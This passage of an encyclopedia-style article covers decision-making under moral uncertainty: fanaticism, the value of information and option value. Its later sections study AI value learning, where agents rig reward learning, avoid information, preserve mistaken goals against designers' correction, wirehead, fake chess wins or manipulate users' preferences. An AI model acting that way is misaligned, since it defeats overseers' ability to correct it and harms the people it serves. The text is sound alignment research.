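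A limit on utility makes the agent extremely cautious once things are going well. Suppose saving n lives has a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving 99,000 lives for certain then has a utility of 0.99. A 99% chance of saving any larger number, even trillions, has an expected utility below 0.99, so the agent should turn it down.

Near the lower limit, the agent takes extreme risks instead. If n deaths have a utility of −n/(n + 1,000), then 99,000 certain deaths have a utility of −0.99. The agent would prefer a 99% chance of a trillion deaths and a 1% chance of none, because the 1% chance of avoiding all 99,000 deaths slightly outweighs the 99% chance of increasing them to a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas find this risk-seeking especially implausible.

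A limit on utility does not even prevent the agent from betting on long shots. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the upper limit, so a benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing. The agent might therefore pass up that benefit for an act that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real.

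A lower limit of −1,000 on the sacred-forest candidate's scores would make cutting part of the forest the council's best option again. But the candidate would then treat a wrong of −2,000 the same as one of −100,000. If the council thinks the larger wrong might be possible, the limit changes the view that the council is supposed to be considering.

### Arguments for fanaticism

The Encyclopedia adapts an argument by Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose a fund can either give a benefit of 1 to one of 1,000 villagers, chosen by lottery, or take a one-in-1,000 chance of giving every villager a benefit of 1.01. Each villager has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get slightly more from the gamble, so the gamble is better for everyone. Choosing it means giving up a sure benefit to one villager and accepting a 99.9% chance of helping no one. The same reasoning works for a million villagers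 or a trillion.

The argument has three premises:

- An option is better if it gives every person a better prospect.
- Choosing the beneficiary by lottery does not change the value of the benefit.
- "Better than" is transitive.

An agent with the limited utility function above would reject the gamble, even though every villager would prefer it. But the argument does not fully establish fanaticism, because its conclusion is compatible with maximising expected average welfare when each person's welfare has limits. One way to establish it is to add the premise that enough additional good lives can make up for any shortfall in value, and enough additional bad lives can cancel any advantage.

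Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, considers a captain who can either save one person on a small island for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving four people on a large island. Suppose the captain doesn't know who is on which island, and every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. Heading for the small island gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival, while heading for the large one gives each a 4/15 chance. The captain should therefore head for the large island, and learning who is where should not change that if every life counts equally. The same reasoning favours any rescue that saves more people on average, however unlikely it is to succeed.

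This version relies on transitivity, impartiality between people, the principle that a rescue is better if it gives everyone a greater chance of survival, and the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good whatever happens. No individual has to gamble on a larger prize, so even people who ignore small probabilities in their own lives could accept it. But the premises contradict one another when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk describes two plans that save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, even though one gives every person a greater chance of survival. He suggests that "better" has no single precise meaning in infinite cases, and that fanaticism about rescues is true on every reasonable meaning.

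Beckstead and Thomas have another argument, based on events the agent cannot affect. A timid theory sometimes fails to favour a chance of creating a large number of lives over a very slightly higher chance of creating a smaller number. Suppose the smaller number of people would exist anyway, in a distant galaxy, in exactly those cases where the first option succeeds. The agent is then choosing between a good chance of creating many lives and a minute chance of creating few, and the timid theory still fails to favour the first.

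Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, traces this argument to Separability, the principle that lives unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, Separability leads to fanaticism, but it also conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose lottery W creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so by stochastic dominance W is better than either. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But Russell lets a coin toss decide whether X or Y creates a single life, while the other creates one life fewer than twice W's number. Together, X and Y always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so neither pair is better.

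Restricting Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept the restricted principle but not the general one.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues from uncertainty about the distant past. If fanaticism is false, an agent who is unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley may have to prefer a long shot to a safe option, while knowing that it would lose this preference whatever archaeologists discovered. Wilkinson finds this absurd. The argument requires three principles: stochastic dominance; the principle that known facts about remote lives do not affect the ranking of options; and Negative Reflection, which says that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better now. It also assumes that enough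 value or disvalue in one place can offset a change in another. But Russell proves that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, so the argument cannot succeed as it stands.

### Gambles better than all their outcomes

Russell's proof relies on a kind of gamble that is better than any of its possible payoffs. In the St Petersburg game, for example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player gets 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every payoff is finite.

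Beckstead and Thomas derive a similar gamble from fanaticism without assuming expected utility theory. Given any payoff, a fanatic must prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger payoff, then prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger payoff to that 1/2 chance, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than each of its payoffs. The argument uses only transitivity and the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The result conflicts with another plausible principle, that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

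*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that people with such preferences violate a version of Independence for infinitely many outcomes. They will choose dominated strategies, reject expert advice and pay to avoid information. For example, suppose a player holds a St Petersburg ticket. Once she learns what it has won, she will pay one unit to exchange the winnings for a fresh ticket, because she prefers that trade to any finite payoff. But a fresh ticket minus one unit is worse than the ticket she has now. She can foresee this, so she will pay a little not to find out what she has won.

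Fanatics also have trouble with infinite goods. If an infinite payoff is better than any finite one, a fanatic must prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, because they can never be completely certain that infinite value is impossible.

Many decision theorists have concluded that unlimited utility is irrational. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead extends expected utility theory so that one infinite expected value can be larger than another. A St Petersburg game that always pays one extra unit could then be worth more than the ordinary game. To use this extension, the agent must give up the Continuity axiom or allow infinitely small probabilities in it. The extension helps to compare the gambles, but a St Petersburg ticket would still be worth more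 than any of its payoffs.

### Positions between the extremes

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems that fanatics also face. The St Petersburg results support the second claim, since they make it hard for fanatics to object that moderates choose inconsistently over time.

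Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rational agents may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, although the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite are both irrational. He thinks that in practice even a minimal principle of rationality will very often require agents to rank options by expected value, because they are already very uncertain about how much value the world contains. When this uncertainty is added to both options, a long shot can stochastically dominate a safe bet that it would not otherwise dominate. Agents keep some freedom in how they rank options when the probabilities are sufficiently extreme.

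A credence of 0.001 is probably not small enough for the council to dismiss the sacred-forest candidate on these grounds, but the council may doubt that the figure is right. Kowalczyk describes an expert who reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be wrong by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so nobody can be confident that the gamble is better than saving one person for certain. The council has a similar difficulty. A credence of 0.00001 would make cutting part the best option, and few people can tell by reflection whether their confidence in a moral view is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

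## Deciding whether to act now or learn first

A council that doubts its own credences might do better to learn more before cutting any of the forest. Suppose it again considers only its two original candidates, with a credence of one half in each, and could find out for certain which is correct. If it acts now, its best option is to cut part of the forest, which is worth 6.5 on average. If it finds out first, it will either cut everything or leave the forest alone, whichever is right, and score 10. The information is therefore worth 3.5, and the council should accept a loss of up to that amount to get it.

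### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who is about to choose. Information is free in this sense if getting it takes no money and has no other drawback, such as lost time, lost opportunities or experiments that might harm the agent. Suppose exactly one of several answers, E₁, E₂ and so on, is true, and the agent can learn which. The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization, so its new credence in any claim will be its old credence in that claim given the answer. EU(A | E₁) is the expected utility of option A given the first answer.

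1. If the agent acts now, it picks one option for all cases and gets the maximum over A of Cr(E₁) × EU(A | E₁) + Cr(E₂) × EU(A | E₂) + …
2. If it learns first, it picks the best option for each answer and expects Cr(E₁) × max EU(A | E₁) + Cr(E₂) × max EU(A | E₂) + …
3. Given any answer, the best option for that answer is at least as good as the one the agent would have picked without it.
4. Every term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, so the second sum is at least as large too.

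Learning first is strictly better than acting now if some answer with a positive probability would give the agent a reason to change its choice. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. Choosing the best tax system for each state separately cannot yield less income than imposing one system on all of them.

Information can be valuable without settling the question, but only if it might change the choice. An argument that will move the council's credence in the human-use candidate to either 0.51 or 0.49 is worth nothing, because the council would cut part of the forest in both cases. Suppose the argument will instead move that credence to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. The council would then cut everything at 0.8 and leave the forest at 0.2. Either choice averages 8 at its respective credence, compared with 6.5 for acting now,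 so the argument is worth 1.5.

Plotting the average score of the best option against the credence p shows the same result. The graph follows whichever of the lines 10 − 10p, 7 − p and 10p is highest, so it is convex (bowl-shaped). Learning moves p up or down without changing its expected value, and on a convex graph such movements can raise the expected height but never lower it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a diagram of this kind in unpublished notes from the 1920s.

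The value of information about values depends on the exchange rate between the candidates, as the averages do. If the clerk was right to multiply the human-use scores by four, acting now is worth 20 and learning first is worth (40 + 10)/2 = 25. The council should then accept a loss of up to 5 points on the ecosystem scale to learn first, instead of 3.5.

### Doubt without the prospect of learning

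*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on an online forum, argues that doubt about its values does not by itself make an agent act cautiously until it knows more. If the agent is certain that no future observation will change its credences, it has no reason to wait. It will act exactly like an agent with a single known value function, the weighted average of all its candidates.

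Suppose the council has a credence of 0.9 in the human-use candidate and expects to learn nothing more. Cutting everything has an average score of 9, cutting part 6.1 and leaving the forest 1, so the council should cut everything at once. At equal credence it would cut only part, because partial cutting scores fairly well on both candidates, not because doubt itself calls for caution. With the clerk's multiplied scores, it would cut everything at equal credence.

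The post suggests that people who expect caution are really thinking of expected information gain, which measures how far an agent expects its later credences to differ from its present ones. This is closer to the truth, but the amount of information doesn't determine whether an agent should delay either. The argument that moves the council's credence to 0.51 or 0.49 conveys some information but gives the council no reason to delay.

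### Irreversible choices

The prospect of learning matters most when an agent cannot undo what it does. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in 1974, as did Claude Henry. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher gives a simple version in which a planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how valuable developed and undeveloped land will be.

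Value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for undeveloped land, and E[…] is an expected value. A planner who overlooks the coming information would replace the last term in the first line with max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}, the expected benefit of whichever use looks better today. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done this. The resulting error is the option value of waiting:

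Option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

This is the value of information to a planner who has kept the land undeveloped. It is never negative, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, and it does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

Now suppose the council will learn next year which candidate is correct. If it leaves the forest standing until then, it can do whatever turns out to be right. If it cuts part of the forest now, it can still cut the rest and score 10 on the human-use candidate, but it can score at most 7 on the ecosystem candidate. The table does not include any losses from delay.

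| Action this year | Equal credence, no more to learn | Equal credence, answer next year | 0.9 in human use, no more to learn | 0.9 in human use, answer next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Cut part | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| Leave | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The columns for a council with nothing more to learn assume that it sticks to its first action. If the council gives the candidates equal credence, it should leave the forest alone this year unless doing so loses at least 1.5 points more than cutting part of it. Even a council that is 90% sure of the human-use candidate should wait if the extra loss is below 0.3 points, although it would cut everything today if it had nothing more to learn.

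An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions that must all hold for waiting to learn to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting can be irreversible too. If the only timber buyer will leave the region before the agent learns whether cutting the forest is desirable, not cutting this year is as final as cutting, and the information will come too late to use.

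The argument for waiting is also less secure when the planner can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours restraint more widely than economists had recognised, except when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

### Keeping options open for future tastes

The forest owner who will retire in thirty years is waiting for her tastes to become clear. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies option value to uncertainty about future preferences. The resulting option value can be a powerful motive for conservation, and under some conditions it has the same effect as discounting future benefits at a lower rate.

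Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and will pick one item from it later. On his account, a menu M is worth the expected value of its best item:

V(M) = Cr(s₁) × max U(b, s₁) + Cr(s₂) × max U(b, s₂) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tastes the person might turn out to have, and each maximum is over the items b on the menu. Suppose the owner thinks the two columns of the original forest table are equally likely to describe her future tastes. A menu with only "cut all" or only "leave" is worth 5 to her, but a menu with both is worth 10. If she knew her future taste, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item, and she would never prefer the pair to each of its members. Preferring the pair therefore shows that she is uncertain about her future taste. Kreps showed that anyone whose preferences over menus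 satisfy some mild conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued menus in this way.

However, those preferences do not determine what is on the list. In an example adapted from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the owner has three possible uses for her land and simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two quite different lists of equally likely tastes would each explain this preference.

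| Use | Scores on tastes 1, 2 and 3, first list | Scores on tastes 1, 2 and 3, second list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

To score a menu, take the best score it offers for each taste and add these up. Menus of one, two and three uses total 4, 5 and 6 on the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Both lists rank the menus in the same order, so her choices between these menus cannot distinguish the lists.

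Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu contains A and a coin toss between B and C. This menu scores 5 on the first list and 4.5 on the second. Adding a coin toss between A and B leaves the first score at 5 but raises the second to 5, so an owner who would pay for the addition cannot have the first list. If each future taste satisfies the axioms of expected utility, such choices determine the list of tastes uniquely. Dekel and colleagues also drop Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse, since a person may want to remove an item that will tempt her. Their method identifies the tastes for which she prefers commitment to flexibility.

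Sadowski (2013) points out that an observer still cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. A taste with a probability of 1/4 and scores up to 40 affects the value of a menu as much as one with a probability of 1/2 and scores up to 20. An observer therefore cannot tell from what the owner would pay for flexibility whether she thinks she will probably love the trees or might love them intensely.

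### When an agent should refuse free information

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones "clearly false". The proof is valid, so any counterexample must violate one of its assumptions. One assumption is that gathering the information doesn't change what the agent is trying to find out about or use up the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it.

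A more serious exception arises if it can be rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an option's value is its worst score plus the sum of each possible improvement multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the agent is averse to risk, and the council with equal credences values partial cutting at 6 + 0.5² × 1 = 6.25.

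Suppose someone now offers this council the free argument that will move its credence in the human-use candidate to 0.8 or 0.2.

- If the argument favours human use, cutting everything is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 and cutting part is worth 6.04, so the council will cut everything.
- If it favours the ecosystem, cutting part is worth 6.64 and leaving the forest is worth 6.4, so the council will cut part.

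The council can foresee both choices, which together give it a 0.1 chance of scoring 0, a 0.1 chance of 6, a 0.4 chance of 7 and a 0.4 chance of 10. The risk-weighted value of reading the argument is 0.9² × 6 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 3 = 5.98. This is less than 6.25, so the council should refuse to read the argument, although reading it would be worth 1.5 to an expected-utility maximiser.

Buchak attributes this to the risk that evidence will be misleading, which relevant evidence nearly always carries and a cautious agent weighs more heavily. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, note that an agent can escape the problem by sticking to the best plan it could make in advance. Here the best plan is to cut everything or leave the forest, depending on which the argument supports, and its value beforehand is 6.4. But the council would have to carry out the second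 half of the plan when it no longer wanted to. Buchak has suggested that avoiding evidence might serve an agent's goals and still be a fault in an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if her kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Their conclusion can equally be taken as a reason to reject that kind of caution.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) includes imprecise credences among the exceptions. Suppose an adviser will name one of the two candidates, and the council thinks his chance of being right is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9 but has no view about where. Before he speaks, its credence in each candidate is exactly 0.5. Afterwards, whichever one he names, its credence in the human-use candidate ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose also that the council judges each option by its lowest average value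 across the credences it holds, and that a fund offers to buy the forest at a price worth 6.3 on both candidates. Cutting part of the forest is worth 6.5 before the adviser speaks but only 6.1 afterwards. The council knows that if it listens, it will sell for 6.3 whatever he says, so it would give up some value to avoid hearing him.

A further exception applies even to someone who accepts expected utility and has precise credences. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly. Suppose the council fears that it will misread the argument and end up with a credence of 0.8 where it should have 0.2, or the reverse. It would then choose an option worth only 2. If the chance of this mistake is q, reading the argument is worth 8 − 6q, which is below 6.5 when q exceeds 1/4. The council may be right to refuse even if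 it is in fact a perfect reasoner, because the decision depends on its present doubt. Neth thinks such doubt is reasonable for anything with a physical brain or a limited computer, since brains can suffer strokes and exact updating is often computationally infeasible. A slight doubt will rarely outweigh the value of useful information, but it means the theorem doesn't hold in every case.

Ahmed and Salow describe evidence that misleads someone even though she updates on it correctly. She glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and she can tell where it points only to within one place either side. If it points to 53, she can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. The glance will therefore make her two-thirds confident of the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. If she can bet 60 cents to win a dollar on either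 answer, looking will lead her to choose the losing bet, so she should not look. The proof does not cover this case because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. One could object that she can always work out what her evidence is, and from that where the hand points, but Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that a glance could reveal so much.

### What counts as evidence about value

To update on an observation, an agent needs some estimate of how probable that observation would be under each candidate. Suppose the steward notices that the absent owner keeps asking about the owls. He thinks an owner who loves the trees is three times as likely to do this as one who loves the income, so his credence that she loves the trees rises from 0.5 to 0.75. He can roughly check the factor of three against other owners he knows, or he can ask her.

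A commenter on the forum post objects that these probabilities are arbitrary and that nothing in the world could show them to be correct. Another participant agrees that the agent's designer has to choose them, but doubts that the problem is prohibitively hard. The kinds of evidence that could help depend partly on what a utility function is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone accepts that a person's preferences are evidence of her utility function. Constructivists hold that preferences define the function, so no other facts are relevant. Their opponents think there may be other evidence, such as introspection. If so, a person could know something about her utilities that her choices do not reveal.

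The council has a harder problem, because more ecological research will not help when both candidates agree about the facts. Suppose several members feel loss when they look at a felled hillside. This supports the ecosystem candidate only if they would be less likely to feel that loss if the human-use candidate were correct. If their upbringing would have produced the feeling either way, they should not change their credences. The council cannot test this the way the steward can, because it has no past cases in which it already knows the correct values.

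Arguments are a more promising source, although they usually don't make anything certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended Good's result to evidence that only makes a claim more probable. Skyrms extends it further, to changes of mind that involve no observation, such as those that come from thinking. His main condition is that the agent trusts its future credences. For example, the council's credence in the human-use candidate, conditional on reflection leading it to a credence of 0.8, should already be 0.8.

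If this condition holds, a month spent reading philosophy can be as valuable to the council as an experiment. The council's present credence must also equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it is sure that the reading will leave its credence at 0.7, it should adopt that credence now and skip the reading.

The condition does not specify which changes of mind the council should trust. The council may have reason to trust a change that comes from careful argument but not one that comes from habit. For example, a villager who expects to get used to a bare hillside has no reason to conclude today that the trees are worth less.

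## Preventing the agent from steering what it comes to value

A villager who gets used to a bare hillside has changed her values without learning anything about what is desirable. An agent that can foresee and influence such changes may steer itself toward values that are easy to satisfy.

Suppose the council must choose between cutting all of the forest and leaving it alone. It will first hire either a timber firm or a naturalist as its adviser and adopt whatever values the adviser recommends. On the firm's values, cutting everything scores 12 and leaving the forest scores 0. On the naturalist's values, leaving the forest scores 10 and cutting everything scores 0. If the council scores each plan by the values it will hold at the end, hiring the firm and cutting everything scores 12, while hiring the naturalist and leaving the forest scores 10, so it hires the firm.

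Evidence about which adviser is right doesn't affect this calculation. Suppose the two scales are comparable and the council is 90% sure that the naturalist is right. The council still hires the firm, even though by its own credences hiring the firm and cutting everything is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, while hiring the naturalist and leaving the forest is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The council would hire the firm even if the fee lowered the score by 1 point on both sets of values, because hiring it would still lead to a score of 11. But this choice is dominated, because the council could hire the naturalist for free and cut everything anyway, which would score 12 instead of 11 on the firm's values and 0 instead of −1 on the naturalist's.

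### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A reward function gives a score to every complete history of actions and observations, so it plays the part of a candidate value function. A learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to the reward functions after each complete history. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that such a process may have:

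- Unriggable: at every point, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows from then on.
- Uninfluenceable: the probability of each reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions do no more than provide evidence about those facts.

In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = P(R | μ₁) × P(μ₁ | h) + P(R | μ₂) × P(μ₂ | h) + …

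Here R is a reward function, h is a complete history, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

The main example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child does not know on which career, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would reveal the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

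Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of getting each answer whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the career whenever the parents would disagree.

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will want White to win is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

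Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse than some alternative on every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, changing only the reward functions can make such a plan the agent's best one. The council's payment to the firm is an example of such a plan.

They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history. But this matching process can require an implausible assumption about the correct reward function. For the child with independent parents, it requires that when both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

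Armstrong and colleagues then simulated the child as an agent on a small grid. Money is north of its starting square and a stethoscope is south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step lowers the agent's score by 0.1. The standard agent believes the first parent it asks. A repaired agent treats whatever the mother would say as correct, and the scores below are based on her answer for both agents.

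| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Repaired agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

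In the first two cases, both agents already know what the parents would say. The standard agent still walks to the mother to hear "banker", because her answer does not count until she gives it. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them. Until it asks, it gives each career half the weight, so it values the money at 4.9.

The fix is to replace the reward function the agent learns with the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructions in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever is in the envelope an hour from now can write its own instructions, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must maximise what would have been there had nobody switched it on.

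This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the result is only as good as the default. If the council's default is to toss a coin between the firm and the naturalist, the agent will average their values. Cutting everything then scores 6 and leaving the forest scores 5, so the agent cuts everything, even though it is 90% sure that the naturalist is right. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

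### Scoring the future by present credences

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and score its later choices by the credences it has today. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that such an agent will tend to resist learning. If the council could find out for free which of its two original candidates is correct, it would cut everything or leave the forest alone. Averaged over today's equal credences, each of those options scores only 5, while cutting part scores 6.5, so the council would refuse the information, despite Good's theorem.

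In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner that avoids this mistake. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) × [P(U₁ | h) × U₁(h) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(h) + …]

The sum is over the complete histories h that might follow, and U₁, U₂, … are the possible utility functions. The agent scores each future using the credences it now thinks that future would justify. Learning first therefore scores 10 again for the council, which accepts the information. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that Dewey's agent cannot simply give itself an easier goal, because the probabilities P(U | h) already determine which events may change its values.

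But this protection depends on how good those probabilities are. The riggable agents in the grid maximise an expression of the same form as Dewey's formula. A council that treats the firm's word as conclusive, no matter how it came to hire the firm, also fits the formula.

Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, its expected future credence in each utility function must equal its present credence. This condition resembles unriggability and has a similar gap. In his example, an agent is unsure whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people. It can either do the easier task three times or the harder task once, but it does not yet know which is easier.

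If the agent hears nothing more about values, it will do the easier thing three times, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source will reveal that the harder thing is right, the agent will do that once, for a utility of 1. It therefore avoids the source, even though its expected credence in each utility function is one half with or without the source's information. To prevent this, Armstrong requires expected credence to stay the same given any fact, including which option is easier. He admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

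He also describes a cruder method, which compensates the agent for changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, it subtracts the amount of v it expects to achieve and adds the amount of u it would have expected without the switch. Suppose the council is about to switch from the naturalist's values, by which it expects to score 10, to the firm's, by which it expects to score 12. It would subtract 12 and add 10, so it would have nothing to gain by causing or preventing the switch. But such an agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

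### When an agent preserves its goals

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps pursuing them. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved a version of this for agents that judge any change to their utility function by the one they already have, assuming that they modify themselves only if they expect a definite gain. He also proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, so that merely faking its own observations would not raise the agent's score.

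*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether agents preserve their goals depends on how they calculate value. It compares three agents that can choose their next utility function as part of any action.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Does it foresee how a change would affect its behaviour? | What it does |
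|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | Adopts a function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Is indifferent to changes, so may make a harmful one by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose an agent whose task is to win at chess finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent does not, because its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues drop Hibbard's assumption about definite gains and prove that *every* optimal policy for a realistic agent is safe in this way. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

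Preserving goals is harmful if the goals are wrong. A realistic agent with a mistaken utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. This difficulty is behind the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off. If learning means replacing one utility function with another, the agent will also want to stop learning. Dewey's design can avoid this because the agent learns by applying a fixed rule for connecting evidence to values, so preserving the rule preserves its ability to learn.

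### Changing other people's preferences

An agent that serves someone else can make its task easier by changing what that person wants. For example, the steward could persuade the forest's owner to stop caring about trees. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposes that an AI system should score the future by the values people have now. It would first learn a model of each person, then use these models to rate a simulation of the future. The system could not raise its score by changing people's values or by creating new people who are easier to please. Hibbard thinks it should relearn people's values from time to time, but he concedes that the proofs about goal preservation do not cover these updates.

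Using present values does not always prevent unwanted influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, even though becoming a poet has changed what he wants.

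Scoring each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment creates a different problem. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more after seeing one. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including satisfying the person's final preferences and satisfying the preferences the person would have had without the system. Each objective either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The strictest allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical model can describe both manipulation and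 welcome persuasion, depending on the situation it is taken to represent, so the model alone may not be enough to determine whose preferences should count.

### Choices that change the chooser

What the forest owner does with the forest may change her tastes. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that expected-value reasoning can fail in such cases. One of her main examples is having a first child.

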